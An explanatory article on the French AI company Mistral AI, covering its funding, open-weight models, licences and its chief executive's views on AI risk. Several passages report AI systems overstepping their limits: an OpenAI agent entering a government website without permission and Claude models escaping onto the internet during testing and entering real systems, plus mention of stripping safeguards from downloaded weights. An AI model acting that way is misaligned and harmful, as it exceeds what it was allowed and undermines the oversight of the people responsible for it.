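# Mistral AI: founding, models, funding and stance on AI safety and open weights

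## Who founded Mistral AI, who pays for it, and why do governments back it?

Mistral AI is a French artificial intelligence company based in Paris. The researchers Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. It develops language models, sells them to businesses and public bodies, and is building its own large data centres. Its products include the chatbot Le Chat (renamed Vibe in 2026) and many downloadable models, the largest of which is Mistral Large 4, from October 2026. The company has more than 1,000 employees. Investors valued it at over €21 billion in September 2026, more than any other European AI developer.

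A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. During training, computers use an enormous body of writing to adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. The weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

Some developers keep their models' weights private. Customers of such a proprietary model usually access it over the internet on the developer's servers, though a few get a copy under a private contract. The developer can change a model on its own servers at short notice, raise the price or cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A bank or a ministry can run it on its own computers without an internet connection.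 It can also train the model further, a process called fine-tuning, which can teach the model the vocabulary of aircraft maintenance or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which appeals to governments worried about losing access to foreign AI but troubles people who worry about misuse.

### The founders and the funding rounds

Mensch, the chief executive, did his doctorate at Inria, France's national computing research institute, where he studied statistical methods for analysing brain scans. In late 2020 he joined the Paris office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and worked for nearly three years on language models, including some that handle images as well as text and some that look up documents while they answer. Lample, now chief scientist, and Lacroix, now chief technology officer, came from Meta, where they specialised in large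 models. École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025) lists Mensch and Lample in the engineering school's class of 2011 and gives Lacroix's school as the École Normale Supérieure.

The founders planned to build a European company that could compete with the large American AI companies through open science, efficient models and a focus on business customers. By June 2023 they had raised €105 million with little more than this plan to show, and their first model, Mistral 7B, appeared only in September. The investors included the American fund Lightspeed Venture Partners, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the advertising company JCDecaux. Estimates put the company's value at about €240 million. If that figure includes the new cash, the first investors bought about 44% of the company.

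Orrick (2025), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, gives the amounts of the first four rounds below.

| Date | Amount | Lead or prominent investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105m | Lightspeed, Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel, JCDecaux | about €240m (estimate) |
| December 2023 | €385m | Andreessen Horowitz, BNP Paribas, Salesforce | over €2bn |
| June 2024 | €600m | – | €5.8bn |
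| September 2025 | €1.7bn | ASML (lead) | €11.7bn |
| March 2026 | $830m for data centres | – | – |
| September 2026 | €3bn | Samsung Electronics (lead), Scaleup Europe Fund, PSG Equity | above €21bn |

The March 2026 money went towards data centres near Paris and in Sweden, and it looks like borrowing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, counts only one round from the €11.7 billion valuation to the €21 billion one, which implies that Mistral sold no shares in between. Excluding the March money, the five equity rounds total about €5.8 billion, more than half of it raised in September 2026.

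Stanciuc also notes that the valuation nearly doubled in twelve months. That is true of the headline figures, but both include the cash that investors had just put in. Before the last round added €3 billion, Mistral was worth about €18 billion, so a share bought at the 2025 price had gained about 54%, still a steep rise for one year.

### What ASML and Microsoft bought

ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines chipmakers use to print advanced circuits, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML (2025) reports a holding of about 11% "on a fully diluted basis", which counts share options and similar rights as if they had already been turned into shares. The purchase made ASML the largest shareholder, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder*.

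ASML's shares came with a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which ASML gave to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. Capital Brief describes this as a kind of board seat, while ASML says it offers "an advisory role" in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions. The announcement does not give ASML a veto. ASML expected mostly industrial benefits in return. The two companies agreed to explore using AI models in ASML's machines, research and operations to get products to chipmakers faster, which made ASML a customer and research partner as well as an owner.

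ASML also invested in the September 2026 round, though Mistral did not say how much. If ASML had not invested, its stake in Mistral would have fallen to roughly 9.5%. Keeping the stake at 11% would have cost about €330 million.

Microsoft's stake was tiny by comparison. In February 2024 it announced an investment of $16 million (about €15 million). That would have bought around 0.7% of Mistral at its December 2023 valuation of €2 billion, and less than 0.3% at its June 2024 valuation of €5.8 billion. The commercial part of the deal mattered more. Microsoft announced that Mistral's new proprietary flagship model, Mistral Large, would come first to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for businesses. This gave Mistral, then ten months old, a way to sell to very large firms.

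Under an agreement announced on 21 July 2026, Microsoft will buy computing power from Mistral. It will use Mistral's European GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, to develop AI and deliver its own cloud services. In a joint statement carried by AAP, the companies call this a multibillion-dollar commitment. Even two billion dollars, the lowest reading, would be 125 times what Microsoft invested in 2024. The companies disclosed neither the exact sum nor the amount of computing power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. Microsoft also put two Mistral models into its business products, with the option of running them on machines cut off from any outside network. It took no new shares, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*,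 and it stayed out of the September round.

Ordinary customers supply the rest of the income. In April 2025 the shipping company CMA CGM signed a €100 million partnership with Mistral. Mistral says it now works with more than 125 large enterprises, including Airbus and HSBC. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that annual recurring revenue was on track to reach $1 billion by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, September 2026).

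That figure is a forecast, since Mistral is only "on track" to reach it. Annual recurring revenue also projects current subscriptions and contracts over twelve months, so it is not money Mistral has already earned. Landauro and Howcroft don't separate sales of models from rent for computing capacity. If Mistral reaches $1 billion, investors will have paid about 24 times recurring revenue. They were paying for growth, but Mistral is still valued far below the leading companies. The same report values Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at $965 billion, about 40 times as much as Mistral.

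### The state as promoter, shareholder and customer

President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral at home and abroad for years. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes him as having made the company a standard-bearer of French innovation. According to its headline, Mistral wants to carry weight in industry and not just in his speeches. In September 2023, when the company was five months old, Mensch joined the expert committee on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up. The later section on his views on regulation covers how he used that access in the fight over Europe's AI Act.

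Mistral also has public investors. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, was already a shareholder by the time of the ASML round, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). It invested again a year later. Luxembourg invested directly in September 2026.

The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the same round. Stanciuc describes it as a fund of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. EQT, an investment firm, won the mandate to manage the fund in May 2026, and the fund invested in Mistral within months. Mistral's announcement does not break down the €3 billion by investor. All the investors in the round together got at most 14% of the company, so the public share must be smaller still and does not amount to state control.

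Governments also buy from Mistral. According to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, the French Ministry for the Armed Forces awarded the company a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, giving the forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies access to Mistral's generative AI. A framework agreement sets the terms on which these bodies can place orders, so it gives little indication of how much they will spend. Luxembourg is a customer as well as a shareholder. Sacra thinks defence and public-sector work gives Mistral access to budgets that governments reserve for suppliers under European control, where American rivals start at a disadvantage.

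Mensch made the political case for such spending in May 2026, when he told the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, that France must not become a "vassal state" of the United States. He warned that using foreign AI in the French armed forces was one way this could happen. He had an obvious interest in this argument, since his company had won its framework agreement with the armed forces five months earlier.

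The worry gained some support in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. An order of that kind can cut off customers who reach a proprietary model through the developer's servers, but a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would still have its copy.

This argument favours open weights more clearly than it favours Mistral. A ministry could also download an American or Chinese open-weight model and keep it. A French developer adds engineers who can adapt the model under French law, some assurance about how the company trained it, and a better chance of getting the next version. These advantages matter to an army, but less to a retailer that wants to summarise invoices.

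It is harder to establish whether the American limits also raised demand for Mistral's products. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers should not compromise their supply chain, but he did not mention Anthropic and gave no sales figures from before and after June. He also said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. A limit on foreign access might explain new customers in Asia, but it can hardly explain new ones in the United States. The Microsoft agreement and the Samsung round both came within three months of the decision, but deals of that size usually take a long time to negotiate, so talks may have begun before it.

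The effect on politicians is clearer. On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European business leaders to the Élysée Palace, where the French presidency published *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI projects. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, justified the effort by pointing to American and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology over the past year, and said investment should go where dependence was most dangerous.

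Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists several projects involving Mistral. The company will develop computing capacity in Europe with ASML, work with Airbus on a generation of low-emission aircraft, and build models with BMW and Siemens for vehicle design, testing and safety simulation. The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Yehaiten (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, rightly notes that this is a projection. Some 80 companies also presented about 30 further projects at the summit, worth a little over €3 billion in total. That figure is firmer but much smaller, and is about what Mistral alone had raised in September.

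### How independent is the independent alternative?

Many of Mistral's backers are not French. Samsung, a Korean company, led the September 2026 round. Other investors included the American funds Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, funds managed by BlackRock, the venture arm of Salesforce, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Stanciuc finds it significant that manufacturers, first ASML and then Samsung, led the last two rounds instead of American venture capital firms, though those firms have kept investing. Mistral names its investors without giving their percentages, so the list doesn't show how much of the company Americans own.

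Mistral's dependence on American hardware may be a more serious problem than its ownership, since a minority shareholder in California cannot delete a French ministry's files. Langer (2026), in *Mistral Supplies Microsoft with European GPUs*, reports that Microsoft is buying capacity on clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so Mistral's largest known infrastructure contract depends on an American supplier. If Washington restricted exports of those chips to Europe, Mistral could keep using the ones it had but would struggle to add more. It would need many more to carry out the plan in its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), which is to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor.

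Europe does have some leverage over the makers of advanced chips, because they need ASML's machines. Under the December pact, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML have also committed to create large chip design centres. But these centres would design chips, not manufacture them, and the chips are for cars, aircraft and robots.

Stanciuc writes that the July agreement with Microsoft revived old questions about sovereignty. Microsoft's commitment helps to pay for data centres in Europe that Mistral might otherwise struggle to finance. But European customers cannot use the capacity that Microsoft takes, and one of the American cloud companies that Europe wants more distance from becomes a main source of Mistral's income. How much this matters depends on Microsoft's share of the machines, which neither company has published.

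Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its announcement of the September round, defines "sovereign" by what the customer controls: data that stays inside the organisation, models it can adapt, private computing capacity, and running systems it can inspect. By that definition, the nationality of a shareholder or chip designer does not matter, so long as the customer is never tied to a single supplier's prices or plans. The company presents its mix of European, Asian and North American investors as an endorsement. It also sells the same idea outside Europe. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a collaboration to support sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East.

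The definition is coherent, but it is narrower than what Macron and von der Leyen are asking for. They want Europe as a whole to depend less on American and Chinese technology, while Mistral promises that each customer will depend less on any one vendor, including Mistral. A French ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own computers furthers both aims, at least with the model it already has. It could keep using this year's weights during an embargo, but they will become outdated, and replacing them depends on Nvidia's deliveries, on investors in several countries and on Mistral's willingness to keep releasing its best models for download.

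## Which models has Mistral released, and how open are they?

Mistral has not always released its best models for download. Its first two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, came out in late 2023 under a licence that let anyone use them for almost any purpose. From February 2024 to December 2025, it either withheld the weights of its flagship models or required businesses to buy a licence. It allowed free commercial use again with Large 3, then added a restriction on cloud hosts with Large 4.

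| Model | Date | Parameters | Licence | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3bn | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7bn (13bn active) | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | unpublished | proprietary | no |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123bn | Mistral Research License | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | unpublished | proprietary | no |
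| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675bn (41bn active) | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128bn | modified MIT | yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion (49bn active) | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | yes |

Mistral has also released many smaller and more specialised models for tasks such as writing code or transcribing speech. In 2025 it often published the weights of only some models in a family. For example, it published the weights of Magistral Small, a model that works through a problem before answering, but not those of the larger Magistral Medium.

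### How a mixture of experts works

Mistral 7B uses all its parameters for every piece of text, so a larger model of the same kind would need more computing for every word it wrote. Mixtral avoids much of that extra computing with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. Mistral did not invent the design, but *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) explains clearly how Mistral's version works.

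Mixtral first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. The list then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, one component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms the token's own list. An ordinary model has one such block per layer. Mixtral has eight, called experts, and a small router that chooses between them:

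1. The router multiplies the token's list by a table of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the two highest scores and drops the other six.
3. It converts those two scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, become shares of about 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The two chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in those proportions.

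As a formula, with $x$ for the token's list, $W_g$ for the router's weights and $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$, the result is:

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{7}\mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x\cdot W_g))_i\cdot E_i(x)$$

The router chooses experts separately for each token at every layer. Going by the dimensions in the paper, the model has about 46.7 billion parameters, of which 45.1 billion are in the experts and 1.6 billion are in the parts they share. Because of this sharing, the total is lower than the 56 billion that the name "8x7B" suggests. Each token uses a quarter of the experts' parameters and all of the shared ones, which makes about 12.9 billion active parameters.

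The word "expert" is a little misleading. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy, and were surprised to find no obvious pattern. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, and sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts each time. Users therefore can't save memory by deleting experts for the subjects they don't need.

Llama 2 70B, a leading open-weight model from Meta, used all 70 billion of its parameters for each token. Mixtral used less than a fifth as many but scored higher on both a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (70.6% to 69.9%) and a programming test (40.2% to 29.3%). Mistral ran these comparisons itself, but a public leaderboard based on users' votes also ranked Mixtral's chat version above every other open-weight model in December 2023.

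### Who can run Large 4?

Large 4, which Mistral nicknamed "Le Chonk", takes the same idea much further. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). The router sends each token to four of 128 experts, and one further expert processes every token, so 49 billion parameters are active for each token, or 52 billion including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

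Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 28% for Mixtral. It is 22 times as large as Mixtral but needs only about four times as much computing per token. That is less than half as much as Large 2, which used all 123 billion of its parameters for each token.

The computer has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token could go to any of them. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, should take up about 238 GB. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, gives the download as 242 GB.

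At 16 bits per parameter, Large 4 would need about 2,100 GB of memory. Compressing each parameter to four bits reduces this to roughly 500 GB, plus the extra memory the model needs while running. A good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB. Mistral 7B, compressed the same way, needs less than 4 GB and fits on a laptop.

The compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The standard version needs eight B300s, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI website. A bank, a ministry or a university computing centre could buy a machine with that many chips. Most small companies and nearly all individuals would have to rent one or pay someone else to run the model.

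Sharing a machine also makes better use of it. Jiang and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models suit computers that handle many requests at once, so a cloud company with thousands of customers will usually get more out of the same chips than an office of fifty people. Many users will therefore reach Large 4 through a hosting company, the kind of business its licence restricts.

### What the licences permit

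Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, is the most permissive of Mistral's main licences. Anyone may use, change and share a model released under it, and sell products built on it, so long as they include the licence and keep the required notices. Mistral cannot withdraw these rights from users who follow the terms.

Mistral released Large 2 under the Mistral Research License, which allowed people to download and study the model but required a paid licence for commercial use.

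Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 and much shorter, but a company has to read Mistral's changes before assuming that the standard terms apply.

Large 4's licence is also an adapted MIT licence. According to KIberblick, anyone may use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, including for profit. But a company needs a separate licence from Mistral if it or an affiliated company runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving outsiders access to the model over the internet, with substantial control over the inputs, settings or training data.

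So without asking Mistral, an insurer can use Large 4 to search its own documents, and a software company can sell an accounting program that uses it to sort invoices. A cloud company needs Mistral's permission to sell its customers direct access to the model, but a service that only forwards requests to a model run by someone else is exempt.

The line between a product and a hosted model is hard to draw. A customer who can type anything into the accounting program's chat window may have "meaningful control over the inputs", in the licence's words. The licence doesn't define how much control counts as meaningful, and KIberblick advises developers of such products to ask Mistral first.

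Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, requires an agreement only from hosts whose corporate group has at least $20 million in revenue, though it also requires very large products to display the model's name. Mistral has no revenue threshold, so even a small European host needs its permission, but it places no other requirements on ordinary products.

### Why "open-weight" is more exact than "open source"

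Programmers call software open source when they can read its source code, change it and rebuild it, under a licence that doesn't exclude any line of business. Large 4's licence excludes hosting companies unless they make a separate deal, so Maier concludes that the model is "open weights" but not, in the strict sense, "open source".

Large 3 has no such restriction, but outsiders still could not rebuild it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, an entry in a database that the Dutch Research Council supports, lists the weights as available. The index found no information about the training data, no training code and no scientific paper. Users can run and fine-tune Large 3, but they cannot check which books or websites Mistral trained it on, or repeat the training to look for mistakes.

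Microsoft, which sells access to Large 3, nevertheless advertised it as "fully open". That is a fair description of the licence, but the release lacks most of what a researcher would need to reproduce the model. Mistral has said that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages, though the number of languages is little guide to where the text came from. It has also promised a detailed technical report.

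A company that only wants to keep its data on its own servers needs the weights and permission to use them, and Mistral provides both for Large 3 and Large 4. These gaps matter more to researchers, to authors who suspect that Mistral used their books, and to anyone who takes "open" to mean that outsiders can examine how the model was made.

### Why give the weights away?

A proprietary model protects its developer from price competition. When Mistral launched the first Mistral Large, customers had to buy access from Mistral or from a partner such as Microsoft. *Mistral Large (Feb '24)*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the price as $4 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. If the weights had been free for commercial use, any cloud company could have offered the same model for less.

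Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, accepting that hosts could sell access to the model without owing Mistral anything. Mistral (2025) listed Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller hosts as places to use it from the first day, and charged $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens, an eighth of the old price. Openness explains only part of the drop, because prices fell across the industry in those years. Large 4's licence stops hosts from selling access without owing Mistral, but doesn't affect most other users.

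Open weights also bring in customers. A company can test the model on its own data before it signs a contract, and outside developers write software that works with it. Many of these companies will then want help. Mistral sells Forge, a service for customising models, and Studio, a set of tools for deploying them. It will also run models in its own cloud, in a customer's private cloud or on the customer's premises. Large 4 makes these services easier to sell because it needs heavy hardware, and few companies have the right chips to spare or the engineers to retrain a model with a trillion parameters.

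Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral directs its argument about losing access to closed AI at businesses as well as governments. Lample repeated the argument to Ortiz (2026) in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*.

Mistral's own history supports him. It announced on 22 May 2026 that it was phasing out Medium 3 and would switch it off on 31 August, according to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks such changes. Customers who used the model through Mistral's servers had about three months to move to another. Mistral began phasing out Large 3 on 31 October, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

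Mistral also sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Le Chat (French for "the cat"), which it launched on the same day as the first Mistral Large in February 2024. A deal with Agence France-Presse in January 2025 let the chatbot search the news agency's archive back to 1983. In February, Mistral released phone apps and introduced the subscription at $14.99 a month. It renamed the chatbot Vibe in May 2026 and has since focused it more on office work and programming. A desktop version, released in November, can work on files stored on the user's computer.

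### How good is Large 4?

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. In between, it trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Large 4's score rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming work by typing commands.

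Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The claim is based on narrow leads. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%. KIberblick also compares them with a proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 46%. It notes too that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, and that Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 4 November.

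Mistral has better evidence from a comparison by the company Surge, in which graders chose between two models' answers without knowing which model had written each. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time each, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56% of the time, and to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

Mistral also promotes Large 4 for cybersecurity, which the section on safety covers. Across a wider range of work it does less well. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large* combines nine tests, including programming, office tasks, science and factual knowledge. These were the scores in KIberblick's comparison on 29 October:

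| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | proprietary | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | proprietary | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 26 |

The three open-weight models above Large 4 are all Chinese. Mistral had said the preview "significantly" outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe, but Maier points out that this comparison leaves out the strongest competitors. Maier still considers Large 4 the best open-weight model from outside China as of early November. It is a big improvement for Mistral, whose next-best model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

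Earlier reports gave Large 4 a higher score. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, put the preview at 38, also behind several Chinese models. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version on 27 October, and the preview's score fell to 25. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that 60% of the new tests are private or have secret answers, and that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points while Claude Opus 5.5 held steady. Developers may have tuned those twelve models too closely to public tests, or the new index may include more tasks that the models do badly. Either way, the model did not get worse in October, because the 38 and the 26 come from different scales.

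DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Large 4 in the index and costs less than a third as much. KIberblick gives the average cost per task as $2.06 for Large 4, $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The weights of DeepSeek's model are also free to download, so a buyer who chooses Large 4 needs another reason, such as faster answers, better results on the buyer's own work, or a supplier in Paris.

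## What do Mensch and Mistral argue about existential risk and regulation?

Arthur Mensch does not believe that AI threatens human survival. He calls extinction scenarios science fiction, accuses the American companies that warn about them of distracting the public, and wants governments to regulate how AI models are used, not the models themselves. His view of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently escapes human control, has barely changed since 2024, but he has shifted on other points. He now says openly that AI agents can behave unexpectedly and that models can help run cyberattacks, and he describes the EU's AI Act, which he fought in 2023, as workable.

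### What Mensch has said

In his best-known remark, Mensch told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can perform tasks at least as well as people. Mensch said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, points out that Mensch was also asking for light regulation in Europe, which gave him a motive to play down the technology's dangers.

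The remark explains why he distrusts people who predict AGI, but it is a poor argument against the prediction. Whether a machine can do the work of an accountant or a chemist is a practical question that doesn't depend on beliefs about God.

In June 2025 Mensch named "deskilling", the loss of abilities people no longer practise, as AI's biggest risk. *Mistral AI CEO says AI's biggest threat is people getting lazy* (2025) reports that he wanted people to keep reviewing what AI produces so that they go on learning. He also dismissed warnings of huge cuts to office jobs. But in May 2026 he told a National Assembly inquiry that he did not rule out a rise in unemployment.

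At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Mensch dismissed warnings about extinction and other extreme risks from AI as "mostly distraction tactics", according to Le Monde's report, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a long essay on dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Mensch said extreme risks were "still science fiction" and the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He added that the companies talking about extreme risks were the ones whose chatbots could exert that influence.

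Mensch's language became harsher during the year. By late September, events had given the warnings more weight. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the dangers, and Amodei had urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standards. The next day Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). Mistral had no plans to slow down. In October he again played down apocalyptic risks on the radio station France Inter (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

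In one sentence of the CNBC interview, though, Mensch said that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser) "can go and do things that you do not expect" when given many tools. This marks a change from two years earlier, when he told TIME that Mistral's models had "predictable capabilities".

### Is a model like a programming language?

Mensch's oldest argument is that a language model is a tool, and that whoever builds something with it is responsible for the result. At a conference in October 2023, he compared models to programming languages, which people can use to write both useful software and malware. A month later he said, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," and argued that governments ban the malware instead.

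Mistral 7B would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main competitors refused to do. Mensch defended this decision in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), saying, "It was not a mistake." He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then tell it what it may not answer. He believed Mistral should supply tools for setting those limits, but whoever released an application should be responsible for distributing it safely.

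In a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarises, Mensch explained how this would also influence model developers. Regulators would require application makers to show that their products work safely, so those companies would look for models they could control and test. That would put "second order pressure" on Mistral and its competitors.

Regulating AI products rather than models could work well for a bank's customer service chatbot, because the bank has a regulator, a reputation and a contract with its supplier. It does nothing about someone who downloads a model to write malware, because that person never puts a product on the market and has no interest in choosing a well-behaved model.

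The comparison with C has another weakness. A programmer can read a C program and find the line that causes a fault, but nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and its developer learns much of what it can do by testing it. Tests can also go wrong. Constantin notes that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped onto the internet three times during testing and had entered an organisation's real systems each time.

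Mensch argues that companies need to contain agents with systems that limit and monitor what they do, and Mistral provides monitoring to its business customers. A system can surprise its users and still be controllable, since people manage plenty of unpredictable machinery by fencing it in. If the American accidents came from negligence, better engineering would prevent them. But they happened at companies with far more money and staff than most of Mistral's customers, and Mistral cannot check whether someone who downloads its weights has any such controls.

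Military customers pose a different problem for the division of responsibility. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). Defence brought in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue at the time. Pope Leo XIV had called for AI to be "disarmed" that same week, and Mensch answered that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as it has threatening adversaries, Gizmodo reports. Many arms manufacturers would make the same argument, but Mensch's plan for civilian AI relies on a regulator that is separate from the user, and the state has to regulate itself when the user is an army.

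### How much does a model help an attacker?

Models are no more worrying than programming languages only if they also give a malicious person little that a library or a search engine would not. This was plausible for Mistral 7B, because the instructions it could give for making bombs had long been on the internet.

Biology is a harder case. The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge of how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, which scientists usually pick up through hands-on work. Human experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI models scored about 45%. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange treats such results as the end of a barrier that many people had counted on to prevent misuse. But a written test cannot show that anyone could go on to make a virus. Moulange thinks the field has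 worried too much about complete beginners, and that people who already have some skill pose the greater danger.

The evidence from cybersecurity is more direct, because the models carried out the attack themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

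The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also ran them with their safeguards off. Outside such tests, OpenAI can make the public version of a proprietary model refuse these requests, and it can close abusers' accounts. But anyone who holds a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards themselves.

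Both Astra models are proprietary, and the best open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by some months. Mensch says that Mistral is "only a few months" from catching the American companies, but Large 4 scores less than half as much as the best proprietary models on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests it will take longer. His forecast also creates a problem for his safety argument, because if he is right and Mistral releases the weights of its next flagship as it did with Large 4, skills like these could soon be available to anyone with enough chips.

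Mensch no longer claims that models are harmless in cybersecurity. He told a French commission of inquiry that they can now orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He added that Mistral's or Chinese models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. He was trying to persuade the army not to let Mythos scan its code, because he thought the scan would create a dependency that France could hardly reverse.

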